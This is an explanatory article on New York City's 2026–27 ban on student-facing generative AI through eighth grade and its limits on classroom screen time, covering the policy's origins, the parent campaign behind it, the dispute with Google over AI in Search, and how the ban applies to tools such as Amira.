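# New York City's 2026–27 ban on student use of generative AI through eighth grade, and its limits on tablets and laptops in class

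## How New York's schools came to ban AI for younger students

On 2 September 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels barred New York City's public school students, from two-year-olds through eighth grade, from using generative artificial intelligence (AI) in school for the 2026–27 school year. The NYC Mayor's Office, in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), counted nearly 600,000 affected students, two-thirds of enrolment in the largest public school system in the United States. High school students may still use a few approved AI tools under a teacher's supervision. The same policy limits how long students may work directly on a laptop, tablet or other computer in class. Students up to second grade may not do so at all, and officials recommend a daily maximum of 30 minutes in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8.

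The policy reversed draft guidance that the school system had published in March 2026, which allowed students to use AI with caution and left most of the decisions to teachers. Three years earlier, the school system had blocked ChatGPT and then welcomed it within five months. Between March and September 2026, the rules for students changed almost completely, while the rules for staff hardly changed.

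### The terms of the policy

*A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the school system's policy page for families, defines generative AI as AI that produces new text, images, audio or other content when a user gives it instructions. ChatGPT is the best-known example. The limits on students do not apply to other kinds of AI, which find patterns or make predictions.

A tool is "student-facing" if students use it directly, as when a child asks a chatbot for help with a paragraph. A teacher's use of a chatbot to plan a lesson doesn't count. The city calls its ban a moratorium because it has an end date, and officials say they will extend or amend it if the year's results justify doing so.

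The youngest students covered are in 2-K, the city's free programme for two-year-olds. The city apparently counts its early-childhood programmes in total enrolment. Its figures of "nearly 600,000" students and "two-thirds" of enrolment imply a total of about 900,000, while the education news site Chalkbeat gives roughly 800,000 for kindergarten through twelfth grade.

Software must pass a data privacy and security review called ERMA (Enterprise Request Management Application) before schools use it. Education Law 2-d, a state privacy law, requires each vendor to sign an agreement on how it will handle student information, and officials use ERMA to confirm that it has done so. Chalkbeat reported that officials expected in March 2026 to add criteria for instructional effectiveness and algorithmic bias by June, but in September Samuels still listed both as outside ERMA's scope. Chalkbeat also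 reported in March that free tools were exempt from the review, while the September policy page requires approval for any tool used with a child.

### Who decides

New York's mayor controls the public schools and chooses the chancellor who runs them. Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels both took up their posts in January 2026. The school system is called both New York City Public Schools (NYCPS) and the Department of Education (DOE). Its governing board, the Panel for Educational Policy, votes on vendor contracts and on proposals such as new schools. Parents sit on Community Education Councils, each responsible for one school district within the city. These councils can pass resolutions, but they do not bind the mayor. The City Council, the city's 51-member legislature, can question school officials at hearings and press the mayor to act.

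Campaigners against AI in schools therefore directed their demands at Mayor Mamdani. As Touré reported in *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* (2026), Kaliris Salas-Ramirez, an East Harlem parent, told a rally in April that since the mayor had control of the schools "he can just say 'Slow your horses'" and drop the June deadline for new guidance. Some of her allies disliked mayoral control. In the AIM Coalition's *AI Moratorium Coalition Rejects DOE Inadequate AI Guidance* (2026), Alina Lewis, a member of the Community Education Council in District 20, blamed it for officials ignoring parent councils' requests to meet the chancellor.

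### The ChatGPT block of 2023 and its reversal

The school system first restricted generative AI in January 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. Los Angeles, the country's second-largest district, had done the same in December 2022, as Mills Rodrigo recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). A New York spokesperson, Jenna Lyle, cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's answers. She said in Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* that a tool that gives quick answers "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills", an argument close to the one officials made in 2026.

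The block was narrower than the later ban in some ways. It covered a single product, which students could still reach on a phone or a computer at home, and schools that wanted to study the technology could ask for access. But it applied to teachers as well as students, and to every grade.

David Banks, then the schools chancellor, dropped the city's restriction on ChatGPT on 18 May 2023. In an essay, *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, he wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what generative AI could do for students and teachers, and that students would work in a world where they needed to understand it. He also played down the restriction, saying that ChatGPT had only been added to a list of sites, including YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, that schools had to request access to. His main example was a middle school in Queens where students asked ChatGPT questions and checked whether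 its answers were accurate, and teachers were trying out AI for grading papers. The current rules forbid middle school students from doing that exercise and teachers of all grades from using AI to grade papers.

In October 2023 the school system announced an AI Policy Lab to develop guidance on privacy, communication with parents and the ethics of letting students use tools like ChatGPT. About 15 other districts were likely to join the lab's network, Klein wrote in *180 Degree Turn* (2023). A year later Banks told an audience of administrators, elected officials and union leaders that AI "can revolutionize how we function as a school system", according to Chalkbeat's *AI's new role in NYC schools* (2024). The system did not set a firm citywide rule in these years. Many schools wrote their own policies, and many others avoided the subject.

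### The draft of March 2026

New York City Public Schools (2026) released its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* on 24 March 2026. Officials called it a "first iteration", addressed it to teachers and school leaders, and invited comments through 8 May. A complete "playbook" was to follow in June, according to the feedback survey for the guidance (2026).

The draft sorted uses of AI by the colours of a traffic light. Green uses, such as brainstorming a lesson plan, were allowed. Red uses, such as letting AI decide a student's grade, were banned. Officials put "student use of AI for research, exploration and creative projects" under yellow, which meant caution, as Gould reported in *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model* (2026).

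Even careful readers had trouble interpreting the draft's colour categories. Gould listed translation as a green use, but Chalkbeat, writing about the same document that week, listed translations for bilingual learners as yellow and said a trained professional had to check them before a student saw them. Both may be right if the draft treated letters to parents differently from classroom material, but teachers would have had to work that out themselves.

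The draft said little about students. Remapping Debate's *But our deal with the devil will be a good one* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes officials' conditions for student use, which included guidance from an educator and "age-appropriate context". It also notes that officials had marked two topics as "under development". One was homework and academic integrity, and the other was cognitive offloading, in which students let a machine do the thinking they are supposed to practise. These were probably the topics that worried parents most. The commentary's broader complaint was that the department had already decided that AI belonged in schools and was consulting only on how to manage it.

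Samuels defended the draft at the time, telling Gould that young people were already using AI and that the system needed safeguards, but "what we cannot do is allow our fear to make us paralyzed." He thought AI could help students who had fallen behind in reading, or students learning English who needed material at their own level. The draft included an admission that nobody yet fully understood AI's long-term effects on how children learn and think. Opponents called that sentence the only indisputable statement in the document and cited it as a reason to stop.

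Most of the substantive criticism concerned the yellow category. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education's AI Guidance* objected that most potential uses fell there and that officials left them to teachers' judgement "without giving them clear direction". Mills Rodrigo points out that almost all student use was yellow, so individual teachers would decide. The department could approve a product for some ages and bar it for others, but once a tool was approved, it was largely up to the teacher whether a seven-year-old should use it, and for what. Katie Anskat, a high school teacher, said in the AIM Coalition's statement that headquarters chose the tools and the schools took the blame when something went wrong.

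People also disputed who had shaped the draft. New York City Public Schools credited "close partnership" with an internal task force, an AI Advisory Council, and the Data Privacy Working Group of the Panel for Educational Policy. Chalkbeat reported that the Advisory Council included people from Google, OpenAI and other companies that hoped for contracts with the city. It also corrected its own story to say that the Data Privacy Working Group had advised on earlier privacy policies, not on the language of the AI guidance. Leonie Haimson, a member of AI working groups formed by the department, had already complained in December that officials had "stymied, sidelined and stonewalled" her group. Two people from the Data Privacy Working Group nevertheless praised the guidance in the department's press release. Chalkbeat's correction still suggests that the department overstated how closely it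 had worked with the group.

### The campaign for a moratorium

Opposition had begun before the draft appeared. A coalition called AI Moratorium for NYC Schools, or AIM, formed in autumn 2025, bringing together parents' groups, privacy advocates, climate campaigners, the technology group of the city's Democratic Socialists and MORE, a caucus within the teachers' union. Its petition, posted by Haimson as *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, covered all grades. The signers wanted no new contracts for products or curricula that use AI, and a pause on existing products that students use directly or that mine student data, including AI built into a curriculum. They wanted the two years used to develop a proper method for assessing risks to learning, privacy and the environment.

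Kelly Clancy, who founded one of the member groups, Parents for AI Caution, told Chalkbeat that the city should carry the "burden of proof" and show why AI was better for her children than a traditional classroom taught by people. That would mean a halt until the evidence comes in. In March, Samuels had assumed that students would encounter AI anyway and asked how to make it safe, which would mean guardrails instead. The September policy moved the city most of the way to Clancy's position for children up to eighth grade and kept something like the March position for high schools.

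The petition had about 1,500 signatures when the draft came out on 24 March. On 16 April campaigners rallied at City Hall Park and delivered it to Ailish Brady, an education adviser at City Hall. Touré put the total that day at nearly 2,000, while a Daily News story carried by ArcaMax put it above 2,200. By late May the petition had more than 3,000 signatures. That is a small number for a system of this size, and on its own it would not have shown much about what parents in general wanted.

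By 24 March five Community Education Councils had passed resolutions in favour of a moratorium, according to the AIM Coalition. The April rally drew some of Mamdani's political allies, including the Alliance for Quality Education, which had endorsed him, and Brad Lander, the former city comptroller, whom he was backing for Congress. In a questionnaire for the 2025 primary, Mamdani had accused his predecessor, Eric Adams, of a "cavalier approach" to AI in schools and promised guardrails before any expansion. Haimson now said that Mamdani was continuing what Adams had started.

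The department gave way first on its proposal for the city's first AI-focused high school. The Panel for Educational Policy was due to vote on it at the end of April, but the plan was on hold by 28 April, when The Star reprinted a New York Times report as *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* (2026).

A department official told parents at a meeting that the department had received more than 6,000 public comments by 8 May, the last day of the comment period, with 48% from educators and 42% from parents. The final count was nearly 6,500, according to a Chalkbeat newsletter. The percentages do not show how many commenters wanted a ban.

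### The retreat

Samuels publicly changed his tone on 26 May, at an event at Bank Street College of Education in Manhattan. "We missed the mark," he said, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026). He said that when he became chancellor, the school system's attitude was that AI was here and schools would have to figure it out. He had thought the public was afraid, but after hearing from families he came to believe that people were angry and that they distrusted institutions, the system's data security and education technology companies.

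That evening he said only that the department was "looking very closely" at restricting AI for the youngest students, and he singled out those aged three to five. The eventual ban runs through eighth grade, when students are about 13 or 14. The largest part of the shift, from a rule for preschoolers to one for two-thirds of the system, came in the three months after the chancellor conceded that the draft was a mistake.

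Pressure in those months also came from well outside the original campaign. On 27 May, the day after Samuels spoke, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools, although she had promoted AI for teachers from early on and still did. On 9 June, 29 of the 51 members of the City Council signed a letter to Mamdani and Samuels. Bamberger noted in *Slow down AI rollout in NYC public schools* that the signers ranged from democratic socialists to a Republican, Joann Ariola of Queens. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the Council's technology committee, also signed, although she had supplied a friendly quotation for the department's press release in March.

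The Council members' letter, published by Class Size Matters as *AI Moratorium Sign On Letter* (2026), mentions the petition's demand for a two-year moratorium but asks instead for an immediate pause with no set end date. The pause would last until the city had developed "rigorous guardrails" with public and expert input, with an exception for lessons about the risks of AI. The members also accuse the department of adding dozens of AI products to a website for teachers in the weeks before the letter, while its own consultation was unfinished. They write that one of these products, Google's Gemini, prompted children as young as third grade to use AI when they wrote or drew.

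Mamdani answered that he was "considering all of the options" and that the previous administration had "hit the gas on AI", as Fordham reported in *NYC council members urge pause on AI rollout in schools* (2026). Banks, who served under Adams, had indeed embraced the technology, and the department had spent a year developing the March draft, mostly before Mamdani took office. But Mamdani's own chancellor had released the draft, with a statement recommending AI as "a powerful tool" for teachers.

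The June deadline passed without a playbook. *NYC paused AI in its classrooms* (2026), a chronology by the civic technology group BetaNYC, dates Chalkbeat's report of the delay to 24 June, the same day as a scheduled City Council hearing on AI in schools. Officials said new guidance would come before the next school year. One reason they gave for the delay was a "shifting national conversation" that had "really escalated" within a couple of weeks, according to another Chalkbeat newsletter. At the June hearing, they struggled to say how many schools were using AI products, or which ones. Schools buy most of their software themselves, and headquarters did not always keep track. The department then sent schools a survey to find out.

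In July Samuels emailed principals and asked them to stop buying educational software until the guidance was final. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* called this the most concrete step the city had yet taken to limit AI in schools. The request covered educational software in general, not only products with AI. Samuels exempted purchases that schools needed to provide legally required services or to open in September. Principals pointed out that many programs they had used for years, including those for grades and attendance, needed a new purchase order every year. One Manhattan principal, who spoke anonymously, said that schools had already planned their budgets and extra help for students around particular programs, and that changing direction in July made this harder.

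Samuels and Mamdani announced the final policy on 2 September, about two months late. Schools opened on 10 September, which left principals and teachers eight days to prepare (PoliticsNY, *AI gets a timeout*, 2026). On the same day Los Angeles put a one-year moratorium on generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students. Parents and teachers in both cities had been organising for tighter rules, and the timing supports the New York officials' remark about a national shift. It is hard to say how much the local campaign contributed to the outcome, but Chalkbeat's *NYC to ban student AI tools in 2-K through 8th grade* (2026) credits the backlash with forcing the city to rethink, and Samuels's remarks in May fit that account better than any other.

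Asked how the city had got from the March document to the September one, Mamdani said officials had always meant the spring announcement as "the beginning of a conversation", according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). The department did ask for comments in March and promise a later version, but nothing it published then suggested that the later version would take AI away from students in ten or more grades.

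### What survived from March

The rules for staff have changed little since March. "Our guidance to teachers hasn't changed," Samuels said on 2 September, and a comparison of the two documents supports him. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons and draft routine messages, provided the tool has passed ERMA. They still cannot use it for grading, monitoring behaviour, counselling, writing special education plans or deciding whom to promote. BetaNYC writes that the red list of prohibited uses largely survived and the rest of the draft did not, but this understates the continuity, since most of the uses marked green for teachers in March are still allowed.

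The city dropped the March draft's "yellow light" for students, which had left decisions about their AI use to teachers. Students through eighth grade may not use generative AI, with exceptions for some students, such as those with disabilities who rely on assistive technology. High school students may use it only in a centrally approved pilot or a career course. Under the March draft, a sixth-grade teacher could have decided whether to have her class question a chatbot and check its answers, as the Queens students did in 2023. Now she may use an approved AI tool to prepare the lesson, but her students may not use one during it.

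The AIM coalition called the result a "step in the right direction", Mills Rodrigo reported. The coalition had asked for a two-year ban in every grade, and the city adopted a one-year ban through eighth grade. Its members still object to the high school pilots and to how freely staff may use AI, and they want parents, teachers and students to take part in adopting the next policy.

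## Which grades and tools the AI ban covers

New York City Public Schools defines the ban in one sentence on its policy page for families: "Software that uses student-facing generative AI is not permitted in grades 2K–8." A product therefore falls under the ban only if it is generative and students use it themselves. The NYC Mayor's Office described the policy more broadly, writing that it "eliminates AI use" up to eighth grade. That would also rule out older kinds of AI, such as a program that picks a child's next maths problem from a fixed set. Schools presumably go by the policy page, since officials defined the terms there.

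Read literally, the sentence would rule out an entire reading programme if it included a single chat button. But Ailish Brady, the mayor's senior adviser for education, said on 2 September that the city would turn off the AI in a product where it could, as with the reading tutor Amira and the HMH reading curriculum, and drop the product only where it could not. Students with disabilities and students learning English keep the tools they need.

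### Companion chatbots in every grade

City Hall also banned companion chatbots, which are designed for personal or emotional conversation, in high schools as well as the younger grades. The mayor's announcement mentions this ban in one sentence, and the school system's policy page does not mention it. BetaNYC noted that the sentence allows no exemption, pilot or supervised use, and that officials gave no reason for the ban in the announcement or at the press conference. As a possible reason, the group cited a Washington Post report about researchers who staged more than 50,000 conversations and found that chatbots would still role-play self-harm with users.

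The ban on companion chatbots adds almost nothing through eighth grade, because the moratorium already bars them as generative AI. High school students may use only five pilot programs and the tools their career courses require. Mayor Mamdani said that none of the five programs is a chatbot, so the companion ban probably matters most in limiting which tools schools could bring in through career courses.

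City Hall did not define "companion chatbot," and students can use a general-purpose chatbot as one. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the school version of Google's Gemini chatbot and found that once a school turns it on, administrators cannot stop students from using it to talk about personal or emotional matters. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the union caucus that belongs to the AIM coalition, told Mills Rodrigo that even adults tend to use chatbots as free therapy, so the city should put more restrictions on high schoolers' AI use. A ban on companion products alone would not protect a lonely fifteen-year-old who confides in an ordinary chatbot, though the separate limits on high school AI do more for that student, at least during school hours.

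### ChatGPT, Gemini and other common tools

The table shows how the rule applies to seven tools that students in eighth grade or below might encounter in class. It does not cover the exceptions for disability and language support.

| Tool | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Banned | It writes text for the student who types the request |
| Gemini on school Chromebooks | Banned | It does the same, and the city has disabled it |
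| AI summaries in Google Search | Banned on paper, unsettled in practice | They still appeared in students' results in November |
| Image and layout features in Canva | Image generation banned, layout help unsettled | A new image fits the definition, but a rearranged slide may not |
| Predictive text | Unsettled | Some versions now use generative AI and others do not |
| Adaptive practice software that generates nothing | Allowed | The ban applies only to generative AI |
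| A chatbot that the teacher operates on the classroom screen | Unsettled | Students see the answers but do not use the tool themselves |

The ban clearly covers ChatGPT. Mamdani said at the press conference that even the high school pilots would not introduce "ChatGPT, Claude or anything similar into our curricula". BetaNYC goes a little further and lists both chatbots as blocked in every grade.

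Even without the ban, few younger students could have used these products through a school account. Jiang (2026) describes the companies' age rules in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*. OpenAI's free workspace for teachers excludes students, and its version of ChatGPT for teenagers runs on personal accounts. Anthropic bars minors from using Claude. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot is off by default in schools, and districts can turn it on only for students 13 or older.

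Gemini was the exception, so the ban affects it most. Jiang described it as the only AI chatbot available to school students of all ages. Until August 2026, Google offered Gemini only to students 18 or older in Google Classroom, which many teachers use to set and collect work. Then Google opened a Gemini tab to every age group. Students could use the tab to turn course material into flashcards, get help with maths and writing assignments, and generate images.

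Districts that had already switched Gemini off for students did not get the tab, but a district that did nothing could end up with a chatbot in its elementary schools. Google also pointed out that it had announced the change in June and that administrators could turn the chatbot off at any time. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that districts had to decide almost immediately, without the usual time to vet a new tool.

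New York officials were slow to say publicly whether they would disable Gemini. When a reporter asked on 2 September, Brady answered about Amira and HMH without mentioning Gemini. Advocates who had met with officials told Chalkbeat that the city would shut it off. In November, Nicole Brownstein, a spokeswoman for the school system, confirmed that the city had disabled Gemini on the Chromebooks it issues to students, as reported in *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* (Gould, 2026). Chromebooks are inexpensive laptops that run Google's software. The city has about 1.3 million of them and has assigned some 500,000 to individual students.

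### The AI summaries in Google Search

Google Search has caused more trouble. Its generative features are AI Overviews, which puts a written summary above the usual list of links, and AI Mode, which lets users ask questions as if talking to a chatbot. Common Sense Media gave both its worst rating for children, "Unacceptable Risk."

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries an AI model writes in response to a search, fit the city's definition of generative AI fairly well. The city disabled AI Mode on students' Chromebooks, but AI Overviews still appeared in their search results in early November, two months into the school year. Brownstein told Gould that the city had asked Google to disable the overviews.

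That same week Google announced new terms for schools. Early in 2027 it will switch off Gemini, Search and Gemini Notebook by default in schools, and administrators will choose which to turn back on. Google said this gave schools "more choice, not less", but they will not be able to choose Search without AI. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told the New York Times that "search and A.I. are deeply integrated", and that students at schools that ban AI would lose access to search. Mamdani replied on X that Google was using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools".

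Google's claim that it cannot separate AI summaries from search is hard to accept on technical grounds. Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly, told Gould that DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, lets people opt out of AI search, and that Google could do the same, even if only for children. Some districts have removed the summaries without Google's help. AI Overviews had disappeared from Los Angeles school devices by 16 November, three days after parents raised the matter with a school board committee, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). The district was probably using another company's software to block them. Fairfax County, Virginia, developed its own browser plug-ins to do so.

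So a school can hide the summaries and keep the links. Google can decide whether to keep supplying Search to a school that does this, unless a court or regulator steps in. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, told Gould that tying the summaries to Search is illegal under antitrust law and that she expects investigations.

On 25 November the Associated Press still described Los Angeles as the largest district to have blocked Google's AI Overviews, which implies that New York had not. If Google keeps to its plan, the city will have to find another search engine, drop web search, or accept AI summaries that its policy forbids. High schools have the same problem, because AI Overviews is not among the tools officials approved for them.

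Naveed Hasan, a member of the Panel for Educational Policy, wants the city to write limits into its contracts so that companies cannot change a product after schools buy it. Kelly Clancy of Parents for AI Caution wants schools to wean themselves off Google and spend more on libraries and books, though she admitted that separating the school system from Google entirely would be "incredibly difficult".

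### Why the line is hard to draw

The other unsettled tools raise the more basic question of what counts as generative AI. The city's definition separates AI that creates content from AI that finds patterns or makes predictions. But in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee, a professor of education at Stanford University, points out that generative AI also works by making predictions.

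A phone's predictive text guesses the next word from the words before it. The language model behind ChatGPT also guesses what comes next, adding each guess to the text until it has written a whole answer. Described this way, the two differ mainly in how many predictions they make and how fast, so there is no obvious line between finishing a student's sentence and writing it.

Predictive text used to work without generative AI, Lee said, but some versions now use it. Students would see the same suggested words either way, and teachers could not easily tell which kind of program produced them. The city defines generative AI as responding to "a user's instructions", and a suggestion that appears unasked does not obviously do that. On that reading, the ban allows all predictive text, but it would also allow a feature that offered, unasked, to complete a child's paragraph, even though officials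 plainly wanted to stop machines from doing children's writing for them.

Canva, a design program popular in schools, has several functions that the rule might treat differently. If a fifth-grader types "a volcano at night" and Canva creates a new image from her instructions, the ban applies. Placing her own photograph on a slide involves no generative AI. Features that suggest a layout fall between these cases, and Klein notes that some of the layout help in Canva and PowerPoint uses generative AI. Under the practice that Brady described, the city could keep Canva and turn off its AI features, but someone would still have to decide which features those were.

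The ban may also cover programs that read text aloud. Klein reports that some of them use generative AI, and the city's definition includes audio. Taken literally, the rule could stop a third-grader without a disability or language exemption from listening to a synthetic voice read a story, though officials probably did not intend that.

The AI ban does not apply to adaptive practice software that makes predictions but generates no content. For example, a program might hold 2,000 fractions problems written by people, use a student's answers to estimate which ones she is ready for, and show her one of those next. The program must still pass the city's data privacy review, and time on it counts towards the separate limits on screen use. If the vendor added a feature that wrote new hints for each student, the city would have to turn the feature off or stop using the program.

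It is unclear whether a chatbot shown on the classroom screen counts as "student-facing". The school system allows teachers to use computers and interactive boards in front of a whole class or a small group. If a seventh-grade teacher types a question into an approved chatbot and the class discusses the answer, no student has used the tool, so the exercise seems to fall outside the ban. But the policy page allows staff to use AI for "instructional planning and operational tasks", and a live demonstration is arguably neither. The case for allowing it is weaker still if students call out the questions and the teacher only types them. Teachers would benefit from a direct answer, since a demonstration is a natural way to teach younger students about AI's mistakes.

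Lee thinks districts that announce a ban mostly mean to turn off chatbots and tools that write students' essays or solve their maths problems. He expects "weird, unexpected edge cases" in which a teacher or parent asks about a product that nobody considered when writing the policy. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education technology nonprofit Digital Promise, sees this difficulty as a reason not to ban AI at all. He told K-12 Dive that banning AI in tools was like asking someone to remove added sugar from their food, because "it is everywhere".

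Clancy called this kind of reasoning "a lazy argument". She told Klein that schools shouldn't give up on restricting AI just because it may be in everything, and that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, agreed that districts can turn off the most problematic features that students use, but she would prefer that schools or communities set the rules rather than a district as large as New York's.

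Clancy's argument is the stronger one on chatbots. Uncertainty about predictive text did not stop the city from disabling Gemini, and a rule can work well enough when most of the important cases are clear. Her claim about pressure on companies has mixed support so far. Two months after New York and Los Angeles announced their bans, Google decided to turn Gemini off by default for schools, as critics of its August rollout had wanted, but in the same announcement it tied Search to AI.

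The ban restricts students' own use of software that generates content, but they may still read AI-generated text. Teachers may use approved tools to prepare lessons, and many websites students use for research publish AI-written material, often without labeling it.

### Early-childhood, after-school and charter programmes

Community organisations that teach during school hours, in public school buildings or in other settings under contract with the city, must also follow both the AI policy and the screen policy. For example, a visiting arts group could not have fourth-graders generate pictures with AI in a lesson. Early-childhood programmes under contract with the city, which include many of its programmes for two-, three- and four-year-olds, must follow both policies as well as the technology rules in a separate handbook for children from birth to five.

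After-school programmes have looser obligations. They are run by community organisations, often overseen by a different agency, the Department of Youth and Community Development. The school system says only that it will give these providers guidance in line with its policy. An after-school homework club in a school library may therefore not have to follow the rule that applies there during the school day.

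Officials have not said whether charter schools must comply, and neither the policy page nor the mayor's announcement mentions them. The ban probably does not bind them, because although they receive public money, they have their own boards, which normally choose teaching materials. Some charter schools share buildings with district schools, but the policy's reference to school buildings concerns community organisations, so it does not settle whether those charter schools are covered.

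### Homework and AI at home

The policy does not address homework or what students do with AI at home. A seventh-grader who has ChatGPT write her essay on the family computer does not violate it, although she may well violate her school's rules on honesty. She should not be able to use Gemini on a Chromebook from school, since the city disabled it on the devices it issues.

On 2 September, a reporter told Chancellor Samuels that students were using AI at home to cheat and asked whether the city could give teachers tools to spot AI writing. Samuels said schools had been dealing with cheating "for quite a few years", according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript. He said the policy sought to limit AI use in school and help teachers learn how to counter its use at home. He promised continued support for teachers and stressed conversations with parents, which he said the state's ban on mobile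 phones in schools had already encouraged. He offered no detection software, common rule on homework, or advice on what a teacher should do with a suspicious essay.

The March draft left this subject for later, and Chalkbeat noted that the September guidance did not seem to add anything specific. The gap is serious because students can easily get AI to do their written homework, and teachers say they do. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* cited an NPR/Ipsos poll in which 55% of teachers said students mostly used AI as a shortcut to avoid work, 57% said it made it harder to judge what students knew, and more than half said their school had given them no guidance on handling it.

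A ban during the school day could still help indirectly. If students write more of their essays in class, without AI, teachers will have samples of each student's own work to compare with their homework. But that depends on how teachers assign and grade work, which the policy leaves to them.

### Los Angeles and the claim to be the broadest

New York City's ban runs through eighth grade, while a similar ban in Los Angeles covers every grade. Los Angeles officials disclosed theirs within hours of City Hall calling New York's policy the "Nation's Broadest Generative AI Moratorium in Schools". *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators told board members at a school board committee meeting that no student could use generative AI on district devices until further notice. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium learned there that one was already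 in place. The administrators had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of a June vote to limit screen time. Kelly Gonez, a board member, had thought that older students could still use AI after completing lessons on digital literacy.

Blume's account suggests that the Los Angeles ban was in force before anyone announced it. If so, City Hall's claim may already have been wrong about grade levels when the mayor made it. His staff could hardly have known, though, since the policy had surprised members of the Los Angeles school board.

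The claim is right about the number of students. New York's ban covers nearly 600,000, more than the total enrolment in Los Angeles, which Mills Rodrigo put at about 378,000 and the Associated Press at half a million. New York's ban also starts with two-year-olds and covers outside organisations that teach during the school day. But New York lets up to 50,000 high school students take part in AI pilots, while Los Angeles administrators said that no students could access generative AI on district devices.

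The Los Angeles moratorium applies only to district-owned devices. Officials there had no policy yet for students' own devices but said they could track AI use by students logged in with a school account. New York's rule refers to software without specifying who owns the device, so it could be broader, at least for a student who brings a personal laptop to class. Neither city stops teachers from using AI.

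By late November Los Angeles had also gone further in practice by removing AI Overviews from its devices, while New York was apparently still waiting for Google. New York's policy can therefore fairly be called the "broadest" by number of students covered, but not by grade level.

No other large district appears to have had a comparable ban in September. Mills Rodrigo found that most districts had avoided banning AI. Tech Policy Press reported that Chicago and Houston had written guidebooks for its use after consulting a company that has helped more than 40 districts draft guidelines. Chicago could still go further than New York, as Axios reported in September that candidates for its school board were signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium on generative AI in the city's schools.

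## Amira and the 38 products whose AI was to be switched off

Amira is a computer program that listens to children read aloud and corrects their mistakes. A spokesperson for its maker, Amira Learning, told Chalkbeat in September 2026 that 222 New York City schools, or about one in seven, used it. Amira was the best known of the 38 products that officials said broke the new AI policy.

On 2 September Brady, the mayor's education adviser, said the city would turn off Amira's AI. By late October the school system had barred the whole program because officials decided its core function could not work without AI, according to 商傳媒's *紐約市禁逾38款學生用AI工具 部分廠商質疑產品誤上黑榜* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports. That decision is consistent with Brady's rule for products whose AI cannot be turned off. It fits less well with a ban on generative AI alone, because most of what Amira does depends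 on speech recognition, an older kind of AI that identifies words rather than composing them.

### What Amira does when a child reads

The tutor that children see is a purple-haired avatar with big, round glasses, according to LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*. Suppose a third-grader reads the sentence "The horse ran home" to it and says "house" instead of "horse". The program then works roughly as follows:

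1. It records her voice through the computer's microphone and filters out background noise, including classmates who are reading to their own computers.
2. Speech recognition software turns the recording into words. Children's speech differs from adults', so companies have to train this software on children's voices, as Schwartz explains in *AI Tutors Are Now Common in Early Reading Instruction* (2025).
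3. The program compares her words with the text on the screen and marks "house" as an error. Over a longer passage it measures how fluently she reads and looks for patterns in her mistakes.
4. It gives her feedback while she is still practising, perhaps by asking her to look at the word again.

Amira tests reading and screens children for dyslexia. It also gives teachers diagnostic reports that help them sort students into reading groups, according to *Amira Learning*, the North Dakota Department of Public Instruction's guide for the state's schools.

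Children have long practised reading on computers, but most older programs had them listen to recorded questions and pick answers from a list. The main educational argument for software that listens to children read aloud is that they can't get through a page by guessing, as they can with a multiple-choice exercise.

### Which steps are generative AI

The first three steps look like the pattern-finding and prediction that the city's definition excludes. Speech recognition finds the most likely words in a piece of audio, and checking those words against a printed sentence is even simpler.

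The stories are probably not AI-generated either. Schwartz reported in November 2025 that the reading tutors then on sale assigned passages from an existing bank, while a team at the State University of New York at Buffalo was developing one that would write passages on the spot. Companies had reason to be cautious about generating passages. When researchers at the University of Texas at Austin asked six commercial AI tools for texts suited to beginning readers, the results were often too difficult or sounded unnatural.

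The remaining question is whether Amira's feedback is generative AI. It is, and the ban applies, if a language model composes a reply to the child's particular mistake, but not if the program picks "Look at the middle of that word" from a set of prompts that people wrote. Amira Learning advertises "personalized feedback", which could describe either method. Schwartz compares the exchange to a conversation with a live tutor, which suggests something more flexible than a fixed script, though a large enough script could handle many of the mistakes that a six-year-old makes.

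If only the feedback was generative, the city could in principle have turned it off and kept Amira as a reading test, but officials decided otherwise. They were right that Amira can't work without AI, since it needs speech recognition to tell whether a child has read a word correctly. But the policy bans only generative AI, and speech recognition isn't generative just because a product depends on it. Either officials found that the feedback was generative and the company couldn't separate it from the rest, or they applied the rule more broadly than they wrote it.

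The answer would also matter to other companies. The publisher Curriculum Associates, for example, owns SoapBox, a speech recognition engine for children's voices, and is building it into its program i-Ready. If recognizing a child's speech counts as generative AI, i-Ready's reading practice would have the same problem as Amira.

The separate limits on devices rule out this kind of tutoring up to second grade, whatever sort of AI it uses. Older students would have had little time for it. Ran Liu, Amira's chief AI scientist, told Schwartz that the benefit levels off after 25 to 30 minutes in a session, and a session that long could use up a third-grader's recommended screen time for the day.

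### The contract withdrawn in December 2024

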